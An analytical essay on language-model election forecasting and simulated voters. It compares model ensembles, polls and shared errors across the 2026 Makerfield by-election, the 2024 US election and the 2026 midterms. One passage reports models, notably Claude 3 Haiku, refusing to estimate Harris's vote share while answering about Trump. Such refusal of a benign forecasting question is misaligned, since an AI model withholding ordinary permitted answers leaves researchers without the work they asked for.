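Reform's predicted share ranged from 38.5 to 80.5 percent across the six models. GPT-5.4-mini predicted 60.7 percent for Burnham, so its Reform share must be between 38.5 percent, the lowest of the six, and 39.3 percent, the most possible given Burnham's share. Grok and Gemini put the Green candidate second and Burnham third, so both gave him less than half of the non-Reform vote. Whittle mentions a "one-in-three chance of calling the winner", which means that only one of the two Claude pilots predicted a Labour win.

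| Model | Labour share | Error on Labour | Error on Reform | Margin error (Labour minus Reform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.7 | +5.9 | +4.0 to +4.8 | +1.1 to +1.9 |
| Claude pilot predicting Labour | 38.5 to 61.5 | −16.3 to +6.7 | +4.0 to +15.5 | −20.3 to +2.7 |
| Claude pilot predicting Reform | below 50 | below −4.8 | +4.0 or more | below −20.3 |
| DeepSeek | below 50 | below −4.8 | +4.0 or more | below −20.3 |
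| Grok and Gemini (each) | below 30.8 | below −24.0 | +4.0 or more | below −28.0 |

One of the models that predicted a Reform win gave the party 80.5 percent of the vote, 46 points too high. That left at most 19.5 percent for Burnham, so the model overestimated Reform's margin over him by at least 81 points.

All six models overestimated Reform's share, so no average of them could be more accurate on it than the best single model. GPT-5.4-mini overestimated Labour's share under Burnham and at least four others underestimated it, so those errors would partly cancel in an average.

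But GPT-5.4-mini hardly leaned toward Labour. In the real election, 10.7 percent of voters chose one of the twelve candidates other than Burnham and Kenyon. GPT-5.4-mini gave those twelve less than 1 percent combined, which inflated the shares of both leading candidates. Burnham's actual two-party share was 61.4 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini put it between 60.7 and 61.2, a tiny error in Reform's favor. On this measure the bracketing practically disappears, because only the Claude pilot predicting Labour could have been too high, and by no more than about 0.1 point. The apparently opposite partisan errors on Labour's raw share come mostly from leaving out the minor parties.

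### The average picks the wrong winner

Even if every unknown figure takes the value most favorable to Burnham, the simple average of the six models puts Reform at least 5 points ahead. It gives Burnham no more than 43.8 percent, which is 11 points too low, and Reform no less than 45.5 percent, which is 11 points too high. GPT-5.4-mini by itself was closer on both shares, and its margin error was under 2 points, compared with more than 25 for the average.

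The median does no better at picking the winner. Four of the six models put Reform's Kenyon ahead, so the two middle predictions of the margin both have Kenyon winning, and so does the median, which is their midpoint. Dropping the Claude pilots doesn't help, because three of the remaining four models predicted what the researchers call a Reform landslide.

The three-times rule explains why GPT-5.4-mini was so hard to improve by averaging. Its margin error was at most 1.9 points, so averaging it with a model that erred toward Reform could help only if that model missed by less than 5.7 points, which means putting Burnham at least 14.6 points ahead. None of the models that predicted a Reform win came close. On Labour's raw share, where GPT-5.4-mini's error was larger, the other model would have needed to give Burnham at least 37.1 percent. Grok and Gemini gave him less than that, though DeepSeek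 might have given him enough.

Averaging the six models barely beat picking one at random. It reduced the expected error in the margin by between 0.4 and 1.5 points, and the average still missed by more than 25. The gain comes only from opposite errors canceling, and the only errors in Labour's favor were GPT-5.4-mini's 1.1 to 1.9 points and, possibly, up to 2.7 points from one Claude pilot.

### What the models missed together

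The researchers say most of the models missed Burnham's personal standing, tactical voting and Restore Britain, none of which appears in a demographic description. Ransom says an electorate built from demographics alone "votes its stereotypes", and the models did reproduce familiar patterns, with older voters and men more likely to back Reform.

In Makerfield the stereotypes strongly favoured Reform. In *Why Makerfield backed Burnham*, the pollster Luke Tryl calls the seat "Reform's to lose" on every standard indicator and notes that about 65 percent of its voters had backed Brexit. An academic comment from Newcastle University (2026) calls the result "a personal triumph" for Burnham and puts Labour's share in Makerfield at only 24 percent in the local elections six weeks earlier. The research agency More in Common (2026), which polled the seat and held focus groups there, found that 50 percent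 of residents viewed Burnham positively and 32 percent negatively, a net rating of +18, compared with −45 for Starmer. Someone who knew only that a voter was 60, white and living in a Labour-governed country would have had little reason to expect a vote for Labour.

Some voters had reasons that no demographic profile would show. More in Common spoke to a man who had never voted Labour but chose Burnham as a protest, because he thought Burnham could change the government immediately and a Reform MP could not. A lifelong Labour voter who supported Starmer considered voting against the party to keep Burnham out of Downing Street.

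Tactical voting is easier to see in the official figures. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens together won 56.4 percent in 2024 and 55.9 percent in 2026, so the left as a whole didn't grow. Labour gained 9.6 points while the other two lost 10.1. Kenyon's unpopularity contributed to this shift. His net rating among Labour voters was −76, and old social media posts in which he made crude comments about women resurfaced during the campaign.

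Grok and Gemini greatly overestimated the Green vote, an error that isn't simply a lean to the right. In their simulations, people under 35 typically voted Green, and the Greens came second. In the real election, the Greens won 0.7 percent. Salford's summary says the models wrote off the Greens, which can't be true of these two. A Green supporter who votes Labour to stop Reform is acting on a guess about what other people will do. A model that simulates each voter in isolation, with only national polls and local results to go on, may well miss such behavior. The researchers suggest letting the simulated voters talk to one another.

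Restore Britain hardly featured in any of the simulations, although it was on the ballot. The researchers blame the models' knowledge cut-offs, the dates at which their training data ends, because the party was founded only in February 2026 and had never stood a candidate for Westminster. If all of Restore's 6.8 percent had gone to Reform, Reform would have won 41.3 percent. Restore's absence from the simulated results could therefore account for GPT-5.4-mini's entire error on Reform, but only a small part of a 46-point error. In Korea, by contrast, the simulations gave the third candidate far too many votes.

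None of this explains a prediction of 80.5 percent, since Reform had won only about half the vote in Makerfield in May. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that a model may output only the most likely choice for each kind of voter. If 55 percent of white men over 60 support Reform, for example, such a model would predict that all of them vote Reform. This could also explain why the models disagreed so widely, because if one model put the group's support at 51 percent and another at 49, their predictions for the whole group would differ. Makerfield is 97 percent white, so describing its voters by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation sorts them into a few large groups.

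The shared briefing could also have contributed, since its national polls and local results both favored Reform. Kang had already concluded from simulations of two Korean parliamentary elections that the method needed each constituency's specific candidates and local issues. But GPT-5.4-mini was given the same briefing as Grok, so the briefing can't be the whole explanation.

Whittle draws a stronger lesson: "Which model you ask matters more than how you ask it." The experiment can't support that comparison, because every model got the same instructions and briefing. In Korea, removing part of the prompt moved one model's prediction by about 54 points, more than the range of Reform shares in Makerfield.

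### Polls and a demographic model

Wikipedia's *2026 Makerfield by-election* (2026) lists five polls of the constituency, and all of them had Burnham ahead.

| Poll | Labour | Reform | Error on Labour | Error on Reform | Margin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survation, May 18–22 | 43 | 40 | −11.8 | +5.5 | −17.3 |
| Survation, May 26–June 1 | 49 | 39 | −5.8 | +4.5 | −10.3 |
| Opinium, June 3–11 | 46 | 41 | −8.8 | +6.5 | −15.3 |
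| More in Common, May 28–June 12 | 45 | 40 | −9.8 | +5.5 | −15.3 |
| Convergent, June 2–12 | 49 | 37 | −5.8 | +2.5 | −8.3 |
| Average of the five | 46.4 | 39.4 | −8.4 | +4.9 | −13.3 |

The five polls got the winner right but shared a large error. Full Fact's *Makerfield by-election polling* notes that each poll reached only about 500 people, and with samples that small, chance alone can shift a lead by about 8 points either way. Averaging the five reduces that to about 3.5 points, so sampling error can't explain a 13-point miss. Late tactical voting could explain some of it. The polls had the Greens and Liberal Democrats on 3 to 7 percent combined, and they finished on about 1. But even if all the voters they lost went to Burnham, that would account for only part of the miss in any of the polls.

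GPT-5.4-mini's margin was closer to the result than any poll's, including Convergent's, which *Making sense of Makerfield* rightly calls the most accurate in the race. This is impressive for a cheap model with a one-page briefing, but it is only one good result from six attempts. The researchers warn that anyone who runs enough simulations will eventually get an eerily accurate one.

A conventional forecasting model shows how much depended on Burnham. In *Labour has no right to win Makerfield*, Walker (2026) modelled the seat for the *New Statesman* using demographics, local election results and national polls. Without Burnham or tactical voting, the model had Reform winning by 14 points. Adding Burnham's effect, taken from polling research, gave Labour a 2-point lead. This 16-point change was by far the largest of the three adjustments. Accounting for tactical voting raised the lead to 3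 points, and including Restore Britain raised it to more than 5. The final version predicted the right winner but underestimated Burnham's lead by about 15 points.

The language models' predictions ranged from a comfortable Labour win to a Reform lead of more than 60 points. If their only error had been failing to account for Burnham's appeal, they would probably have clustered somewhere near Walker's first figure. The models shared an error toward Reform, but they also had individual errors that differed greatly, and almost all of those favoured Reform too.

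### Choosing a model before the count

Whittle says that on polling day "you would have had no principled way of choosing between" the models. That is a good reason not to rely on any single model, but it isn't evidence that averaging them works. In Makerfield, the average of all six wrongly showed Burnham losing, while a model picked at random had a one-in-three chance of naming the right winner.

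The remark is also too strong if the forecaster can use evidence from outside the simulation. Polymarket, a prediction market, put Burnham's chances at 94 percent at 2 p.m. on polling day, and Metaculus, a forecasting site, had closed the day before with Labour's chances at 88.3 percent. A week before the vote, Shackle (2026) reported in *Exploring Political Sentiment in Makerfield*, based on interviews with residents, that tactical voting was "very much in play" and that Restore Britain was complicating the race. The researchers also noted in their post, before the result came in, that GPT-5.4-mini was the model closest to the polls.

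The polls gave a sensible reason to prefer GPT-5.4-mini, but a forecaster who has good polls may not need the simulation. The polls would also have been a poor guide to how far to trust the model. They had Burnham ahead by 12 points at most, so anyone who used them to reject the predicted Reform landslides would also have had good reason to reduce GPT-5.4-mini's predicted Burnham lead of about 22 points, making a nearly perfect prediction worse.

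## The 2024 US presidential election: models that missed in the same direction

In the 2024 US presidential election, most language models overstated support for the Democrat, Kamala Harris, who lost all seven swing states to Donald Trump. Researchers found this lean both when they asked models questions directly and when they used them to simulate voters. Most of the models they tested are from 2024 and now outdated, but a 2026 model leaned the same way when researchers used it to repeat one of the simulations.

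### Harris's favorability

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of direct questions. The study gave twelve models a fixed survey of more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July 23, two days after Joe Biden left the race, until November 12. Parikh and colleagues compared its answers about the candidates' favorability with five polls that they drew at random from an archive.

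Nine configurations gave usable figures for Harris, counting a model with and without web search as two. Averaged over the campaign, all nine overstated her favorability. The median was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were above 80. The closest to the polls were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than either, and Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search. A single answer may not reflect a model's usual lean. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 42 percent on September 23, well below its average.

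Combining these models would not have helped much. Parikh and colleagues put the models' overstatements of Harris at roughly 10 to 40 points. If the median prediction is 60, two models are above 80, and none overstates her by less than 10 points, the simple average must be at least 14 points too high, compared with about 10 for the least biased model. The median is less sensitive to the two extreme models but is still 10 to 15 points too high.

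Web search didn't remove the lean either. Models with search could query Google, read the results and search again before answering, so they could have looked up Harris's poll numbers. Their answers changed more often from day to day but were not consistently closer to the polls.

For Trump, the models' average predictions were within about 10 points of one another. They were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls and above the other three, by as much as 10 to 15 points for ABC News and Ipsos. Most of this disagreement is between the polls. Quinnipiac and ABC News ran theirs on the same five days in August, but these gaps imply that their results for Trump differed by around 15 points. Quinnipiac phoned likely voters, while ABC News surveyed all adults online. The polls are too far apart to establish which way the models erred on Trump.

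The choice of benchmark affects the Harris figures too. The models were asked for the result of an exit poll, which covers only people who voted, but three of the five polls covered adults in general. This mismatch may account for some of the error, but it is unlikely to explain a 30-point overstatement.

### Refusals, and beliefs about the public

GPT-4 and the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro without web search gave no usable percentages for either candidate. Claude 3 Haiku answered about Trump but refused to answer about Harris, often with a reply about avoiding "partisan predictions". Parikh and colleagues suspect that the companies' election safeguards caused these refusals. Because of the refusals, an ensemble can include different models for each candidate. It is also impossible to tell whether web search improved Gemini's prediction for Harris, since the version without search gave no prediction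 to compare.

These errors don't show that the models favored Harris, since the question was about what voters thought. A model that favored Democrats would presumably also have understated Trump, which the models didn't do consistently. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of varied coverage of Trump to learn from, but much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. This could explain why the errors on Harris were larger, but not why they were all in the same direction, since a lack of information could just as easily make a model's estimate too low as too high. Explaining the shared direction requires a shared cause, such as training text that overrepresents Harris's supporters.

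The models' answers to other questions in the same data set were less consistently favorable to Harris. Many models refused to name a winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred one. They asked each model how voters as a whole, and each candidate's supporters, would answer exit-poll questions, and calculated which mix of supporters would produce the overall figure. For example, if a model predicts a certain answer from 80 percent of Harris voters, 30 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of all voters, its predictions imply that Harris has 60 percent of the two-candidate vote. The models' answers implied a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others.

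A forecast dated the day before the election was much more confident. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, asked a model for each candidate's vote share in every state and recorded the probability it assigned to each whole number from 0 to 100. Harris won 303 electoral votes to Trump's 235 on the resulting map, and she won in 95 percent of cases. The same method had reproduced the 2020 result to within half a point per state on average, but the model could have learned that result in training. Bradshaw and colleagues found the Democratic lean only in swing states.

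The 95 percent figure also overstates the certainty because it is calculated as if the states were independent. If a model wrongly puts Harris ahead in Pennsylvania, it will probably make the same mistake in Michigan and Wisconsin. Ignoring shared errors, whether across states or across the models in an ensemble, makes a prediction look more reliable than it is.

### Simulated voters in every state

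ElectionSim, a system from 2024, builds its simulated voters from real social media users. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulations of the election, each with about 330,000 of these voters. Each voter's profile included their state, demographic attributes and social media posts. In the original simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote out each vote. The new one used SII-Decision-27B, a 2026 model that Duan and colleagues built from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. This model gives a probability for each candidate instead of writing an answer, and Harris's predicted share is the average of her probabilities. Duan and colleagues ran every voter with the candidates in both orders, so a preference for whichever name comes first should largely cancel.

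The table shows the errors on Harris's two-party share, in percentage points.

| | Actual share | GPT-4o-mini | SII-Decision-27B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 47.2 | −0.6 | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Georgia | 48.9 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Michigan | 49.2 | +4.1 | +5.5 | +4.8 |
| Nevada | 48.4 | +4.9 | +13.1 | +9.0 |
| North Carolina | 48.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Pennsylvania | 49.1 | +1.7 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
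| Wisconsin | 49.6 | +1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Mean signed error, 50 states and DC | | +2.3 | +3.7 | +3.0 |
| Mean size of error, 50 states and DC | | 3.1 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

The two models clearly erred in opposite directions in only seven of the 51 contests. Their average beat the better model in three of those: Arkansas, Oklahoma and Wisconsin. Over all 51, the average missed by 4.7 points, much worse than GPT-4o-mini alone and only 0.1 point better than the expected result of picking a model at random.

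The average predicts 48 winners correctly, compared with 46 for GPT-4o-mini and 47 for SII-Decision-27B. It corrects mistakes that only one model made, such as SII-Decision-27B's prediction that Harris would win Wyoming, which overstated her share by 34 points. But both models wrongly predicted that Harris would win Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania, so their average does too.

Both simulations used nearly the same voters and posts, so those materials could have caused the shared error. Two preliminary runs with Jev, a commercial model that also returns probabilities, are evidence that the materials don't fully explain it. One run used a different pool of voters and no social media posts, and it still overstated Harris's share. In that run, liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats defected to Trump. Across all four runs, the average overstatement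 was between two and six points.

The newer model's lean is surprising because its training data very likely included reports of Trump's victory. But SII-Decision-27B is a fairly small model designed for quick decisions without written reasoning, so its lean is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The 2026 Senate races are a cleaner test because their results came too late to be in the training data.

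### Georgia and Pennsylvania: the shared error changes sign

FlockVote, the swing-state simulation by Zhou and colleagues, shows that models can share an error toward either party. Its simulated voters have eight attributes, including occupation, education and religion but not party. Each voter divides their vote between Trump, Harris and a third option for other candidates or staying home. The third option received 28 percent of the vote in Pennsylvania with Claude and none with Llama 3.2, so Harris's share of the two-party vote is the fairest comparison. The errors below are measured against the same official results as in the previous table.

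| Model | Georgia, no background | Georgia, neutral background, first set | Georgia, neutral background, second set | Pennsylvania, neutral background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max (April 2024) | +2.6 | −4.5 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-Max (September 2024) | +10.6 | +10.4 | +9.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | +6.1 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.9 | +2.1 | −13.7 | −21.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +9.1 | +4.0 | −11.2 | −16.7 |
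| DeepSeek-V2.5 | −4.3 | +0.2 | −9.2 | −14.1 |
| Average of the six | +3.6 | +3.0 | −3.7 | −8.9 |

Zhou and colleagues report two different sets of results for Georgia with neutral background information. In the first, five of the six models overstated Harris's share. In the second, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek understated it by 9 to 14 points, and the average error switched from overstating her share to understating it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two sets used different versions of the background, since the paper prints a long one and a short one.

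In Pennsylvania, Zhou and colleagues also tested three smaller models. Mistral understated Harris's share by 14.2 points, Llama 3.2 by 20.7 and Llama 3.1 by 30.4. With these included, eight of the nine models erred toward Trump, and the average of all nine understated Harris's share by 13.2 points. The background text given to every model can produce a shared error or reverse one, so the shared error in an election isn't a fixed property of the models.

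Zhou and colleagues write that every model predicted a Republican win in Pennsylvania, and take this as a sign that their method is robust. But in their full results, the September version of Qwen-Max had Harris ahead by about a point. The agreement among the other models is weak evidence of their accuracy, because GPT-4o had Trump ahead by 4 points and Llama 3.1 had him ahead by 56.

The best single model beats the average in every column of the table. That model is GPT-4o in the first column, DeepSeek in the second and the April version of Qwen-Max in the last two. Zhou and colleagues used that version of Qwen-Max for their main simulation, which got six of the seven swing states right, and they call the choice "fortuitous". Compared with picking one model at random, averaging reduces the expected error by a third to a half in Georgia, but only from 9.4 points to 8.9 in Pennsylvania, where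 the large errors all point the same way.

### Asking the same model again

Rerunning one model removes only its random noise, and Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found little of it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. They gave both models profiles of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, and compared each predicted vote with the respondent's reported vote.

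Each model predicted every respondent's vote five times, with settings that allow its answers to vary. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. A model that predicted a voter's choice incorrectly usually did so all five times, and taking the majority of the five answers did not significantly reduce the largest error for any racial group.

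A further test suggests that this happens because Claude treats everyone in a group as if they voted alike. When Qi and colleagues told it only a voter's gender, race or education, it chose the same candidate for each group in all 20 repetitions. Fuller profiles weakened this effect, but even with all the information, Claude's predicted gap between men's and women's votes in 2020 was about 3.6 times the real one.

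The way a model's runs are combined can also affect the error. Suppose 60 percent of a group voted Democratic, and a model picks the Democrat for each member in 60 percent of its runs. Averaging the runs gives the correct share, but taking the majority answer for each voter puts the whole group's votes down as Democratic, an error of 40 points. In these elections, the choice of method changed the group errors by no more than 1.5 points because the runs rarely differed.

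Averaging different models can at least combine different partisan leans, but averaging repeated runs of one model is unlikely to be much more accurate than a single run.

### Small national errors, large group errors

Claude's error on the national vote share was never more than 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. In 2016 it understated the Democratic share by 9.4 points among men and overstated it by 8.6 among women. These errors largely cancelled, leaving a national error of 0.1 point, so checking only the national total would have missed them.

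In 2020, Claude understated Biden's share and Llama overstated it, so averaging their predictions would cancel some of the error. Qi and colleagues report the national errors without a sign, but their other figures show the direction.

| Error on Biden's share, 2020 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | −3.1 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| Men | −10.6 | −2.7 | −6.7 |
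| High school education or less | −10.8 | −6.3 | −8.6 |
| Native American respondents | +13.5 | +13.6 | +13.6 |

The two models' national errors have opposite signs, so their average is more accurate than either model. In each of the three groups, however, both models erred in the same direction, so the average is no more accurate than the better model. The average is very close to the national result but is off by almost 7 points among men. The figure for Native Americans is uncertain because the sample included only 89 of them.

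These hidden errors matter when someone uses the same simulated voters to predict a different electorate, because the errors cancel only for a particular mix of voters. In a state where few people have more than a high school education, both models would probably understate the Democratic share, and averaging the models would not correct this.

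## The 2026 US midterms: simulated voters, polls and shared errors

The Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority in November 2026, according to Stevenson's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (2026), and took all six races that the Cook Political Report, an election-rating newsletter, had called toss-ups. Both simulated voters and real polls had understated Democratic support.

### Fourteen Senate races

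For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns fixed their predictions for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote. They started from a population table with 21 million cells, one for each combination of traits, and adjusted it to match the 2024 election result and national figures on party identification in 2026. They then drew 1,000 profiles per state and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each person was to vote for each candidate.

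The table compares the simulation with polling averages from the same day. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses more weight than the MAE does. All errors are in points on the Democrat's two-party margin, and a negative error means the estimate understated the Democrat.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 8.3 | 6.4 |
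| Mean signed error | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| Variation in the error between races (standard deviation) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners right, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared RMSE is the squared mean error plus the variance. The Republican lean accounts for almost half of the simulation's squared error and about a third of the polls'. Without either lean, the polls would still be more accurate than the simulation. The vote counts were preliminary, from two days after the election. One extra correct winner means little in 14 races.

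Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this result suits its business. The same three researchers had already argued against simulated respondents in June, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026). They fixed their predictions in advance, so they couldn't choose a simulation after seeing the votes, but they still chose which design to test. Smith (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion for the nonprofit Pew Research Center in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, but found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In Verasight's study, GPT-6 Sol usually got the direction of those differences right but made them too small.

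### Averaging the simulation with the polls

Averaging the simulation with the polls could not have removed the Republican lean, because both had it. If the simulation gets a weight of $w$ and the polls the rest, the mean error on the Democratic margin is

$$-(3.8 + 1.9\,w).$$

Any mixture therefore understates the Democrats by between 3.8 and 5.7 points. An equal-weight mixture understates them by 4.75 points, about a point worse than the polls alone.

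An average could still have a lower RMSE than the polls if the two methods missed in different states. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors across the 14 races. From the figures in the table, the equal-weight average has

$$\text{RMSE} \approx \sqrt{38.3 + 15.5\,\rho}.$$

This is below the polls' 6.4 only if the correlation is less than about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5 the RMSE is 6.8, and even at −1 it would be 4.8. The real correlation was probably well above 0.2, since both predictions would have been too low in any state where the Democrat did surprisingly well.

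### Errors that all the polls share

Polling researchers studied this problem long before anyone simulated voters with language models. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues analyzed 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. For each race, they separated the error common to all its polls from the differences between polls. In Senate races, the average absolute shared error was 2.1 points on the two-party share, or about 4.2 points on the margin.

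The RMSE of a single Senate poll was 3.7 points on the two-party share, compared with the 2.0 that random sampling alone would produce. If the shared errors roughly follow a bell curve, their average size of 2.1 points implies an RMSE of about 2.6, which would account for about half of a single poll's squared error. Averaging seven polls, about the number per Senate race in the data, would then reduce the RMSE from 3.7 to 2.8, and averaging more polls could not reduce it below about 2.6.

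Over the whole period, the errors centered on zero. Polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, but that direction was not consistently Republican or Democratic, so a forecaster could not subtract a known lean. Five days before the 2026 election, Morris and Marriner wrote in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (2026) that everyone was worried about polls understating Republicans, as they had in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Adjusting the polls for that would have made them less accurate. Stevenson compared five organizations' final Senate polls in the toss-up races and found that every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. The organizations' average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson.

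Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, finds that Democrats beat their final polling averages in 18 of 22 Senate races. They led national House polls by about 9 points and were on track to win the national House vote by about 14. Morris blames pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. His own poll weighted all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes matched Trump's 1.5-point win. But among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won by 5.2 points, close to her lead of about 5 points in The Voter Poll, a survey of people who did vote in 2026. Those definite voters favored House Democrats by 15.2 points, a better prediction than the published polls made. Morris thinks the pollsters who relied most on people's past turnout made the largest errors.

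The evidence is not fully independent, because Verasight both conducted Morris's poll and supplied data to The Voter Poll. Morris acknowledges that his check would miss one kind of error, which would arise if Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less willing to answer surveys.

Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, offer another explanation. Some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so. When a pollster weights remembered votes to match the real result, those who still say they voted for him get too much weight. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate this makes a typical national House poll about 2 points too Republican, or 1 point on a more cautious estimate. That is less than half the 5-point miss, so both explanations could be true. Pollsters who use the same weighting or turnout rules make the same mistakes.

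### Why the simulation leaned Republican too

The simulation may have made the same turnout error as the polls, because the researchers had matched its population to the 2024 result. In the Voter Poll, Harris's 2024 voters backed House Democrats by 97 percent to 2, and Trump's backed Republicans by 91 to 7. If the 2024 voters who returned in 2026 had kept Trump's 1.5-point advantage, Democrats would have led among them by about 4 points. The survey found a 5-point Harris advantage in this group, which gave Democrats a lead of about 10. A simulation that kept the 2024 balance would understate the Democratic margin by about 6 points, even if it predicted every individual vote correctly.

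That is very close to the simulation's lean of 5.7 points, but the match may be a coincidence. The calculation uses national House votes, but the test covered Senate races in 14 states, and the model's vote probabilities may already reflect some differences in turnout. Faulty memory can't be the problem here, because the researchers used the actual 2024 result rather than what people remembered.

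GPT-6 Sol's largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. In The Voter Poll, those 2024 nonvoters backed House Democrats by 71 percent to 25. Because the model tends to understate differences between groups, it may have put them closer to an even split, which would also have pushed its predictions toward the Republicans.

The 2024 and 2026 studies differ too much to show that language models leaned Democratic in 2024 and Republican in 2026. The largest 2024 errors that Parikh and colleagues reported concerned Harris's favorability, and a voter can dislike a candidate and still vote for her. The two 50-state vote simulations are a fairer comparison. They overstated Harris's two-party share by 2.3 and 3.7 points, while the 2026 error on the same scale is about 2.9 points in the other direction. But the 2024 simulations based their voters on social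 media users, while Verasight based its voters on a population table adjusted to Trump's win. Verasight also tested only one model, so its result can't separate GPT-6 Sol's own lean from the effect of the voter profiles.

Another 2026 simulation, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), leaned the opposite way, toward Democrats. The researchers gave simulated voters biographies and memories of major events, then asked them first whether they would vote and then for whom. The simulation put Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the national House vote, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues describe this as a persistent leftward bias. Compared with the actual result, though, the simulation was about 5 points too Democratic and the polls were about 5 points too Republican.

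| Error on the Democratic margin | Simulation | Polls | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Senate races, mean (Verasight) | −5.7 | −3.8 | −4.75 |
| National House vote (Jonaitis and colleagues) | +4.7 | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The House simulation and the polls erred in opposite directions, and their average would have been almost exactly right. In the Senate races, averaging would have been less accurate than using the polls alone. Before the election, a forecaster would have seen one simulation to the right of the polls and another far to their left, with no obvious reason to trust the one on the left.

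The design of the simulated voters affected the results. Jonaitis and colleagues also ran a version with only demographic profiles, which was less favorable to Democrats. In the fuller version, they randomly chose some voters to receive news before answering, and those voters leaned more Democratic than the rest, although the uncertainty is large.

### When every model reads the same polls

A chatbot that can search the web may find the polls and repeat them. If several chatbots do this, their predictions all share the polls' error and lose any differences that might have canceled it.

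In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, an informal test from two weeks before the election, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, which party would win each chamber of Congress. He first told them to consult polls, betting markets and his forecasting model, and all ten predicted that Democrats would win both. He then told them to ignore those sources and reason from the map, history and the national mood. All ten still predicted a Democratic House, but six now predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate, with probabilities of 55 to 65 percent.

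The polls made the chatbots agree with each other and made their Senate predictions correct. It was worth losing the disagreement to predict the winner, but it is less clear whether it was worth it for predicting the margin. If ten chatbots all repeated a national lead of 9 points, their average would also be 9 points, but the real lead was about 14.

Wheeler's test is weak evidence about the size of the effect. He got one answer per chatbot in each round, and not all the chatbots followed the rules. Perplexity searches the web automatically, so it had current numbers in the second round too, and Meta's chatbot used the Senate map from 2024.

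False information can spread by the same route. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated most of its surveys. Innovating for the Public Good had been collecting answers about 63 midterm races from seven services, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and ordinary Google Search. Its paper, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), reports that Wedgewood's numbers appeared in 869 answers covering 15 races, only about 0.6 percent of the answers collected. None of the 869 cited the firm's own website. Most cited sites that compile polls, which had listed Wedgewood's numbers beside real ones. All seven services gave Wedgewood's numbers in some answers, so consulting a second chatbot would have been a poor way to catch the error.

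Controlled experiments on other tasks give some idea of how shared information affects models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) compares several models on a classification task, with and without retrieved reference text. With the text, the weakest model's agreement with each of the others rose by roughly 15 to 25 percent. But the models also became more accurate, which itself makes them agree more often, so the higher agreement doesn't show that their remaining errors became more alike.

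*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) is more relevant to the question. Schneider and Schramm had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 yes-or-no questions. In one condition, all three models received the same three pieces of background information, and in another, each received a different piece. The group's forecast was the median of the three. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.693.

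| Information | Average single forecast | Group median | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different piece for each model | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.067 |
| All three pieces for every model | 0.529 | 0.501 | 0.028 |

Individual forecasts were slightly more accurate when every model had all the information, but the group forecast was more accurate when each model had a different piece. Combining the models helped more than twice as much in that second case, as one would expect if shared information makes errors more alike. Schneider and Schramm were studying whether models improve after reading one another's forecasts, so they did not test this difference or report how closely the models agreed. They also found no significant benefit from the background information, so the pattern may be due to chance. Polls are far more informative about an election than those snippets were about their questions,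 and withholding polls from some models could reduce accuracy more than the extra disagreement would improve it.

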